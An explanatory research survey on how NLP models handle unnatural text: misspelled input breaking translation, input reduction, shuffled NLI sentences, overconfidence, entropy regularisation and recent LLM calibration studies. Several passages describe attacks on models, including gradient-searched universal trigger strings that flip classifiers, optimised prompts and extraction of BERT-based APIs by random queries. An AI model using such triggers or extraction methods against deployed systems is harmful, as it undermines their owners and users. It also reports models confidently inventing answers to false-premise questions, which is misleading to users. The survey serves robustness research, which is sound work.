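# Unnatural text as a test of language systems: overconfident classifiers, broken translation, universal triggers and model extraction

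## What is unnatural text, and why give it to a language system?

Unnatural text is a sequence of words or characters that a competent writer would not produce. It may be misspelled, shortened, scrambled, random, or put together by an optimisation program. Researchers in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language) test classifiers, translators, question-answering systems and text generators on such text, partly because ordinary users make typing errors and spammers may look for odd strings that get past a filter. They also want to understand how the systems work. A system can do well on normal sentences by several methods, some of which have little to do with what the sentences mean, and unnatural text sometimes reveals which method it is using when normal sentences seldom do.

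Unnatural text can be misspelled, as in the old internet joke that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are". Most English readers get through it without much trouble. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) gave a German version to Google Translate and got back a paragraph about boulders. Unnatural text can also be shortened. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a model the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and a paragraph containing the answer. They then removed words from the question until only "did" remained. The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence (the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses) rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

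In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" into "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". They also shuffled its companion sentence, and a model gave the shuffled pair the same label as the original. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, went further from natural text by drawing words at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary. One result began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and a sentiment classifier rated it negative with a probability of 76.54%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a computer search to find the string "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from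 86.2% to 29.1%.

### What a model receives

Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and everything after that is arithmetic on those numbers. This partly explains why misspellings cause errors. A reader sees "wrod" as "word" with two letters swapped, but a vocabulary of whole words has a separate entry for it or, more likely, none. A model that works with parts of words receives an unfamiliar sequence of fragments.

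Since embeddings are numbers, we can calculate the rate at which the output changes as each number changes. The gradient is the list of these rates. If the rate for one number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The papers here use gradients to change the input instead. Feng and colleagues used them to estimate which word of a sentence matters least to the prediction, and Wallace and colleagues used them to estimate which replacement word would push the prediction furthest towards a chosen error. These can only be estimates because tokens are discrete. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie", so the search has to try the promising swaps and keep the ones that work.

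Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which researchers call white-box access. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see answers. Belinkov and Bisk used no gradients for their misspellings, and Krishna and colleagues assumed only queries. Gradients from one model can still help against another that can only be queried, because an input built for one model often has the same effect on another, which is called transfer. Wallace and colleagues built some of their strings with the gradients of two models and found that the strings also sharply reduced the accuracy of a third, whose gradients they had not used.

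### The three tasks

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. The simplest is sentiment classification, in which the system takes a sentence, often from a film review, and outputs a probability for "positive" and one for "negative".

Natural language inference is the task of classifying how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the standard dataset, SNLI, by using photo captions as premises and having online workers write the hypotheses. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker had to write three sentences: one definitely true of the photo, such as "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), one that might be true, such as "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral), and one definitely false, such as "The pets are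 sitting on a couch" (contradiction). SNLI holds 570,152 such pairs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes a later dataset, MNLI, which was built in a similar way but takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

None of the three labels means "this is not a sentence". Sinha and colleagues point out that, on the usual theory of meaning, the task is undefined for scrambled text, because a string with no truth conditions cannot entail anything. "Neutral" is arguably the least bad choice, but nobody trained the models to use it for such text.

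In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the stretch of the passage that answers the question. The usual dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. A typical model gives each position in the passage one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. Researchers grade the predicted answer by F1, which scores its word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. In this first version of SQuAD, every question has an answer in its passage, so the training data contains no questions that a model should decline to answer.

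### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's last step starts from one raw score per label. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the notation of Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, label *i* receives

$$\mathrm{smax}(v)_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j}}$$

where *v* is the list of scores. Suppose an inference model produces the scores 2, 0 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the sum is 9.39, and the probabilities come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

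The three labels' probabilities have to sum to one (rounding aside), so none is left for the possibility that the input is nonsense. Low scores for every label might have indicated that none fits, but softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −8, −10 and −10, but the probabilities are still 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 because the common factor cancels in the division.

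Such a model can spread its probability evenly across the labels. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how even the spread is. The worked case has an entropy of 0.96 bits, while giving each label a third yields 1.58 bits, the maximum for three labels. That even split is the closest the classifier comes to "don't know", but it is still ambiguous, because an ordinary pair of sentences whose correct label is in real doubt would produce the same split. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the share of answers that turn out right, or higher than the input can justify.

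### Rubbish examples

Researchers described this problem in image recognition before it was studied in text. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the categories a classifier has learned. A rubbish example, in the sense later adopted in work on text, is such an input that a model nevertheless classifies with high confidence. Ideally, the classifier would assign nearly equal probabilities to all the categories. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to networks that classify handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. One network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors.

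The same experiment suggests that softmax, which forces the probabilities to sum to one, explains some of this problem but not most of it. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be near zero at once, the error rate dropped to 68%, but the average confidence in the errors was still 87.9%.

They attributed the rest to linearity. If a network's scores grow roughly in proportion to its input, they become more extreme as inputs get further from the training data, and noise is very far from it. A radial basis function network, which responds only near points it has learned, made no errors on the noise, though networks of this type generalise poorly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later cast doubt on part of this explanation. It tested the explanation on adversarial examples, which are real images with small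 changes that flip the label, and found that the networks were unusually non-linear in exactly the direction of those changes. That result concerns small changes to real images, so it provides little evidence about distant noise.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the worst cases. Their program repeatedly mutated images and kept the ones a network scored highest. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable static that a digit-recognition network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on the "lion" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that images of real lions occupy, so an image can lie deep inside that region without looking like a lion. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was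 could lower its confidence in such cases.

Adding a label for nonsense is an obvious repair, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network with its fooling images as an eleventh class, and repeated this through 15 successive networks. Their search found new fooling images at 99.99% confidence every time. With a much larger network for photographs, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Krishna and colleagues tried a question-answering model whose training data included unanswerable questions, and it marked 97.2% of their random queries as unanswerable. An extra label seems to work when the nonsense is easy to tell from real data and nobody is searching for inputs that fool the model. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same limit when they trained a network to make no errors on plain noise, because changing the noise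 by one gradient step fooled it again.

Feng and colleagues argued that questions cut down to a word or two fit the definition of rubbish examples. The definition rests on human judgement, however, and a pattern can mean nothing to a person while carrying real information. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, hid 95% of the pixels in small photographs and found that classifiers remained confident. New classifiers that learned only from the remaining 5% lost very little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. On their reading, the leftover pixels hold valid statistical patterns of the dataset, and the confidence is not simply a malfunction. (A network that had processed the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may have passed on some of the information.)

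### Two opposite failures

Krishna and colleagues study model extraction, which means training a copy of a model on the answers it gives to queries. In their survey of earlier work, they write that unnatural text makes models overconfident (Feng and colleagues), breaks translation systems (Belinkov and Bisk) and causes text generators to produce disturbing output (Wallace and colleagues). They add their own finding that random words can serve as training material for the copy. Their summary is accurate, but two of the failures it groups together are close to opposites.

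In the translation case, people can read the text but the system fails on it. Belinkov and Bisk showed a German passage with scrambled letters to a native speaker unfamiliar with it, who translated it easily, while leading translation systems failed. With shortened questions and random queries, people cannot make sense of the text, but the system answers anyway. Krishna and colleagues asked three people to answer nonsense questions that separately trained models had all answered the same way. The people gave exactly the models' answer 22% to 23% of the time. On real questions, they matched the reference answer 77% of the time.

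The two failures also need different repairs. A model's output should stay the same when misspellings change only the surface of a text, but it should change when the text becomes gibberish and loses its meaning. Progress on one failure can worsen the other. Belinkov and Bisk built a translation model that averages the embeddings of a word's letters, so letter order makes no difference. It treats "wrod" exactly like "word", but it also cannot tell "silent" from "listen".

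| Kind of text | How researchers make it | Can people read it? | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled | Swap, shuffle or mistype letters, or insert errors from real writers | Mostly, unless the letters are fully shuffled | Failed to translate it |
| Shortened | Remove the least important word again and again | The words, yes; the question is lost | Gave the same answer, often with high confidence |
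| Scrambled | Shuffle the order of the words | With difficulty | Often gave the original label |
| Random | Draw words from a vocabulary | No | Answered, sometimes with high confidence |
| Optimised | Let a program swap tokens until a chosen output becomes likely | Usually not | Gave the output the program was aiming for |

Optimised text fits the table least well. A film review with three stray words in front of it is still readable, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed on text people can read, even if the three words mean nothing. Optimisation also doesn't always produce gibberish. One string that Wallace and colleagues found was the single word "nobody", which made an inference model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics easily detect the ungrammatical strings, which gives an attacker a motive to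 look for ones that are harder to detect. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced strings that look natural to people and still work. Other strings fall in between. Melamed and colleagues optimised a replacement for the request "Name two ways to aerate soil" and obtained "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which still lets a reader identify the topic.

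## Why do classifiers stay confident when most of the words are gone?

Feng and colleagues produced the one-word question "did", which a model still answered correctly, using a procedure they named input reduction. It deletes the least important word of an input, checks that the model's prediction hasn't changed, and repeats. They were examining a common way of explaining classifiers, which highlights the words that contributed most to a decision. If the decision really depends on those words, they should remain after the unimportant ones are deleted. Instead, the deletions often left one or two words that made no sense to people, and the models were nearly as confident as before.

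### Deleting one word at a time

Input reduction needs a measure of importance, and Feng and colleagues start from the leave-one-out method. Let *x* be the input, *y* the label that the model chose for it, and $f(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gave to that label. The importance of the word $x_i$ is the confidence that the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

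where $x_{-i}$ is the input with that one word missing. If the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.30. If the confidence rises, the importance is negative, and such words are the first to go. This affects how we should read the results. The procedure requires only that the answer stay the same, but at every step it favours the deletion that costs the least confidence, so it drifts towards inputs on which the model is sure.

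Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each word. The gradient gives an estimate for every word in the sentence from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each word's estimate is the sum of the numbers in its embedding, each multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that number. It estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rates stayed constant. The rates do change in a real network, but Feng and colleagues found that the estimate selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

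Always deleting the least important word can lead to a point where every further deletion changes the model's prediction, even though a different order would have allowed more deletions. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which tries deleting several of the least important words at each step and keeps several shortened versions. With *L* words left, it considers max(1, min(5, *L* − 3)) candidates, which is five while at least eight words remain and one when four or fewer remain. The search checks each shortened version against the model's original prediction, not the correct answer. In question answering, the model must select exactly the same stretch of the passage as before.

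One of their examples shows every step. The passage describes where two American football teams practised. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table gives the model's probabilities for the start and the end of its answer.

| Question | Start | End | Next word to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
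| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the (the first one) |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The model's answer is "Stanford University" in every row. "Broncos" is the only word in the question that distinguishes the two teams, yet it ranked as the least important word by gradient. The model picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities, and that product goes from 0.80 for the full question to 0.84 for "Where did practice Super?". It falls to 0.20 when "Where" is removed, so the model uses the question to some extent. The pattern would fit a model that picks a place name near the word "practiced" without using the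 team's name.

An ordinary heatmap of the full question would have exposed this flaw by leaving "Broncos" unhighlighted. Other flaws appear only after a few deletions. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only one minor word had been removed. Feng and colleagues use the term second-order sensitivity for cases like this, where a small change to the input barely changes the prediction but reorders the importance of the words. A heatmap of the complete sentence can therefore mislead readers about what the model would do with a slightly shorter one.

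### What people could do with the remains

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on SQuAD questions, SNLI pairs and visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question or hypothesis, not the passage, premise or picture. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

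To test whether this confidence was justified, they took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and said which of the two they preferred.

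| Task | People on full inputs | People on reduced inputs | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The model would score 100% on the same reduced inputs, but only because of how the experiment selected them, so the human results are more informative. People could no longer do the task on SQuAD or on entailment pairs, and outside VQA they showed little preference between the words the model had kept and words kept at random.

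Feng and colleagues concluded that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, but their SNLI figures suggest that this is too strong. Workers' accuracy on neutral pairs hardly fell, and on contradictions it was still 60.60%, where blind guessing would average 33%. High accuracy on one label is weak evidence, because workers who chose "neutral" whenever a hypothesis made no sense would do well on the neutral pairs without using the words. But that habit would lower their accuracy on the other two labels. If workers got no information from the text, they would choose each label at the same rate for all three kinds of pair, so the three accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 140.9% on the reduced pairs and 208.0% on the full ones, so by this measure the workers kept a little over a third of their advantage over guessing.

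A single remaining word could still help the model. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis has shrunk to "couch", contradiction is a fair guess. Earlier research had also shown that SNLI hypotheses contain enough telltale wording to train a model that never sees the premise. But some reduced inputs support a different label from the one the model predicts. The premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" came with the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", which the model rightly called a contradiction with 0.977 confidence. After input reduction cut the hypothesis to "dancing", the model still answered "contradiction" with 0.706 confidence, although the premise describes people dancing.

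Carter and colleagues, who found classifiers confident on 5% of a photograph's pixels, note that Feng and colleagues did not analyse whether the leftover words reflect real statistical patterns in the dataset. A test of transfer gives a partial answer. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. That would be surprising if the leftover words were a quirk of one network, and it suggests that both models had learned the same associations between words and labels. With photographs the corresponding test went the other way. Carter and colleagues' leftover pixels allowed the network that had selected them to reach 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, managed only 25.8%. (There were ten classes of photograph and three SNLI labels, so two models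 agree by chance more often on SNLI.)

Some reduced inputs, then, keep a cue that people can also use, and some probably keep a cue that is real in the dataset but that readers can't see. In others, such as the Broncos question, the deletions removed the one word that settled the answer. Confidence of 0.93 is hard to justify there, even though the answer happens to be right.

### Where the confidence comes from

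Classifiers of this kind learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts their parameters to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. Training does this by reducing the loss, which for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. In the earlier example, the scores 2, 0 and 0 give the first label a probability of 0.79. If that label is correct, the loss is 0.24 (with natural logarithms). Tripling the scores to 6, 0 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, but it raises the probability above 0.99, cuts the loss to 0.005 and lowers the entropy from 0.96 bits to 0.05. A network that already labels its training examples correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss just by making its scores larger. If one of the other labels was correct, the same tripling raises the loss from 2.24 to 6.0, but a network that has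 fitted its training data closely makes few such mistakes on that data.

Overfitting, or too much training, might explain this confidence. Feng and colleagues tested the idea by running input reduction on copies of their SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The early copies behaved much like the final one, so stopping training sooner would not have helped.

They put more weight on what the training leaves out. The loss is computed only on complete questions, all of which have answers in SQuAD, so nothing in it penalises a confidence of 0.93 on "Where did practice Super?". The network still has to output some probability for such an input, and that probability depends on what it learned from full questions. If "Where" and "practice" were enough to find the answer to the full question, they are enough for the fragment too.

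A second explanation builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that nearly linear networks give extreme scores far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) turned this idea into a theorem. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units with a linear last layer divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, its scores follow a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where *V* is a matrix with one row per class and *a* is a list of constants.

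Now start from an input *x* and move outwards by multiplying it by a growing number α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some distance the path enters one region and never leaves it. From there on the scores are $\alpha Vx + a$. The constants stay fixed while the gaps between the classes grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching one. With the constants at zero, going three times as far out takes the scores from 2, 0 and 0 to 6, 0 and 0, the same tripling as before. In Hein and colleagues' statement, if no region's matrix *V* has two identical rows, then for almost every *x* and any ε > 0 there is an α > 0 and a class *k* such that

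$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

and the probability tends to one as α grows. They consider the condition on *V* very weak, and it is hard to imagine an ordinarily trained network that violates it in all the regions that matter.

Corrections applied to the output therefore cannot fix the problem. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. An input then has to be further out to get the same confidence, but it can still get it. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because the classifier is highly confident on these inputs. Feng and colleagues had made the related point, about reduced inputs, that temperature scaling matches confidence to accuracy over a whole dataset, so the confidence on any particular input can still be badly wrong.

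It is doubtful how much of this applies to text. Hein and colleagues note that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, so the theorem does not directly cover even photographs, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Text is more restricted still, because word embeddings come from a fixed table and cannot be scaled up at will. The two models that Feng and colleagues tested with reduced SQuAD and SNLI inputs also relied on LSTMs, recurrent units whose outputs level off instead of growing without limit. Reduced questions are not obviously far from the data either, since the Broncos question became unanswerable after losing a single word. Feng and colleagues remark that their rubbish examples differ from image noise in this way. The gap in the training therefore looks like the better explanation for shortened text, and the theorem mainly shows that a classifier can be highly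 confident on strange inputs without any special malfunction.

### Training a model to be unsure

If the fault lies in what training leaves out, one can put the missing cases in. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest versions, and trained the models further to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

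The first part is the usual maximum likelihood on ordinary examples. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced example and *H* is entropy, so training pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over the labels when the input is a reduced example. The constant λ, which balances the two parts, was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. The method is called entropy regularisation.

The retraining barely changed performance on ordinary inputs. The SQuAD model's score went from 77.41 to 78.03, SNLI accuracy from 85.71% to 85.72%, and VQA accuracy from 61.61% to 61.54%. Feng and colleagues then ran input reduction again on the retrained models. It stopped earlier than before, leaving an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question, which had previously been reduced to "did", was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52.

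People also did better with the new reduced inputs. Their SQuAD score rose from 31.72 to 51.61 and their VQA accuracy from 40.60% to 51.85%. Part of this gain must come from having more words to read. But in the comparison with random deletion, which controls for length, the share of workers who preferred input reduction rose from 53.70% to 62.75% on SQuAD, so the kept words were also better chosen.

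The choice of training examples matters, and random ones seem to be too easy for either text or image models to learn much from. When Feng and colleagues instead used randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths, neither accuracy nor the words left by input reduction improved. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give every class the same probability on random noise, but confidence was still high on images close to the noise. They got much better results when the training searched around each noise image for the version that produced the highest confidence and penalised that one.

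Natural language inference improved least. Human accuracy on reduced entailment pairs rose from 27.66% to 32.37%, compared with 76.40% on the full pairs, and accuracy on reduced neutral pairs fell from 52.66% to 50.50%. The hypothesis that had shrunk to "dancing" now shrank only to "two man dancing", which the model still classified as a contradiction with 0.717 confidence. These tests covered only shortened text, so they don't show whether the retrained models would also be less confident about random words. A separate "no answer" option would also be clearer than an even spread of probability, which is still ambiguous.

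### Do large language models have the same problem?

Feng and colleagues studied networks from around 2017, each trained for a single task. Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats the experiment on recent large language models, keeping the model's answer fixed, recording its confidence and testing people on the remaining words. The most similar studies remove something other than words, or remove words in a different way.

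Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked examples in a prompt that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software testing technique that cuts a text into segments, removes those that don't affect the result, and repeats the process with smaller segments. Six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters still produced the same formulas for two test cases after an average of 65.3% of the characters in the examples had been removed. Labels and formulas tended to remain, while explanatory prose was removed. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a similar surplus in the reasoning that models write before answering. On average, 46% of the steps could be removed, and the original answer stayed the same in 86% of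 cases. Both experiments left the question intact, so an unchanged answer may be reasonable. Neither result shows what a model does when the words that define the question are deleted.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from the questions given to eight models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest filter removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs. Stricter ones keep only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters got stricter, to single digits in some cases, but the limit on answer length also tightened from level to level, down to 20 tokens at the strictest, which may account for part of the drop. Under the mildest filter, GPT-5.4's answers grew by 18 tokens on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 13, while GPT-4o's stayed the same length.

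These models may still have the 2018 problem, even though their accuracy falls. A grammatical filter deletes words regardless of how that affects the model's answer, whereas input reduction searches for deletions that leave the answer unchanged. A model can therefore lose accuracy under the filter and still give the same answer on many nonsensical fragments. Adeyemi and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the extra words might be caveats, guesses at the missing text or more working.

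There is much more evidence about confidence on ordinary, grammatical questions, most of it about stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The earlier experiments used the softmax probability instead, which many commercial systems do not reveal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released up to 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

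One of their tests is closer to the Broncos problem because it varies how far the information in the question can justify an answer. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that its prediction is within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Across all margins, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the true average of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5%, compared with a true average of 52.8%.

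Newer systems do fairly well on questions that nobody could answer from the text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *Confidence Bench*, a quarter of them unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored 15 models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. On the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to state 25%, as someone who is guessing should, but they were right more often than that.

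On this test, those strong models behave as the 2018 classifiers should have behaved on "Where did practice Super?". But a question about a kiosk is grammatical and clearly unanswerable, and the models are prompted for a probability. A fragment that has lost one decisive word looks more like an ambiguous question, and the evidence on those is less encouraging. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask the user to clarify.

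The way recent models are trained also complicates the account of overconfidence given above. Developers first train a base model by maximum likelihood to predict the next token, then train it further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after that second stage. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens and reported its average gap from accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the gap was 6.6 percentage points in the base model, 11.8 after instruction training, and 16.7 once the prompt was also formatted as a chat. For the small Gemma 3 model, it went from 6.2 to 42.1. So maximum likelihood doesn't inevitably produce badly overconfident models, at least on questions that resemble the training text. This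 is compatible with Feng and colleagues' argument about the missing cases, which concerns inputs that training never covers, but it counts against blaming the loss function for overconfidence in general.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. They showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the identical answer came from the user.

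Small models that run on a phone or laptop can still be confident when they are wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, whether its answers were right or wrong. They also gave it 110 grammatical questions with a false premise, for instance about something that does not exist, and it confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of them. Three other small models did so for between 7.3% and 26.4%, so size alone does not explain the problem. Asking the same question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed cut the confident inventions from 75% to 3% in their trial, though it required extra runs. The same check would catch a reduced question only if the replies to it varied, and apparently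 no published study has tested whether they do.

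## Do models notice when scrambled word order destroys the meaning?

Shuffling keeps every word in a sentence but scrambles the order, unlike input reduction, which only deletes words. In 2020 and 2021, three groups shuffled the test sentences of standard benchmarks and found that classifiers usually gave the same answer as before, with nearly the same confidence. Researchers still disagree about whether the models or the benchmarks are at fault.

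Most of these classifiers were BERT-family models, which first learn to fill in hidden words in a large body of ordinary text (pre-training) and then learn one task from labelled examples (fine-tuning). All three groups tested RoBERTa, a later and stronger version of BERT.

### Scrambled pairs of sentences

Sinha and colleagues scrambled the premise and hypothesis of natural language inference examples, making 100 versions (permutations) of each pair in which no word kept its original position. The hypothesis "He and his associates were operating at the level of the metaphor" became "his the and metaphor level the were He at associates operating of". Its premise was nearly the same sentence with "weren't" instead of "were", and RoBERTa labelled the pair a contradiction both before and after the scrambling.

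They described three ways a model might respond. Model A treats scrambled text as meaningless and always answers "neutral". Model B fails to interpret the text and picks a label at random. Model C ignores word order, so it gives the scrambled pair the same label as the original. Researchers call this a bag-of-words model.

To compare real models with these, Sinha and colleagues defined a family of measures that they named permutation acceptance. A model accepts a permutation if it gives the scrambled pair the dataset's label for the original pair. Let $a_i$ be the share of pair *i*'s permutations that the model accepts. For a test set of *N* pairs and a threshold *x*, the measure is the share of pairs whose $a_i$ is above the threshold:

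$$\Omega_x = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\, i : a_i > x \,\}\big|$$

They mostly used two thresholds. $\Omega_{\max}$ counts a pair if the model accepts at least one of its permutations, and $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ counts it if the model accepts more than a third, the rate expected from guessing. They also calculated $P^c$, the average of $a_i$ over the pairs the model labels correctly in normal order, and $P^f$, the same average over the pairs it gets wrong in normal order but accepts at least once when scrambled.

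Suppose a test set has four pairs with six permutations each. The model labels two pairs correctly in normal order, and accepts all six permutations of one and three of the other. It mislabels the other two pairs, and accepts one permutation of one and none of the other. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Three of the four pairs have an accepted permutation, so $\Omega_{\max}$ is 75%, and two have more than a third accepted, so $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is 50%. $P^c$ is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, and $P^f$ is one in six, or 17%.

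The table compares two real models on MNLI with the hypothetical ones. The figures for the hypothetical models follow from their definitions, assuming that the three labels are equally common and that the bag-of-words model is as accurate as RoBERTa. InferSent is an older recurrent network.

| Model | Normal accuracy | $\Omega_{\max}$ | $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ | $P^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always "neutral" | – | 33% | 33% | 33% |
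| B, guesses | – | about 100% | below 50% | 33% |
| C, bag of words | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 84.2% |

Sinha and colleagues emphasized the 98.7% most because it means that for nearly every pair, including many that RoBERTa gets wrong in normal order, some scrambled version gets the right label. But this number is weak evidence that a model ignores word order. A model that guesses has 100 attempts at each pair, so its chance of missing the right label every time is (2/3)<sup>100</sup>, which is practically zero. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, finding the successful permutation also requires knowing the right label in advance.

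$P^c$ is more informative. RoBERTa's 70.7% is a little over halfway between the scores expected from guessing and from a bag-of-words model. Its probabilities on the accepted permutations were heavily concentrated on one label, so it wasn't guessing. InferSent scored closer to a bag-of-words model, so RoBERTa, the newer network, was more sensitive to word order. However, the newer networks were also more confident about scrambled pairs. A Chinese version of the test gave similar results.

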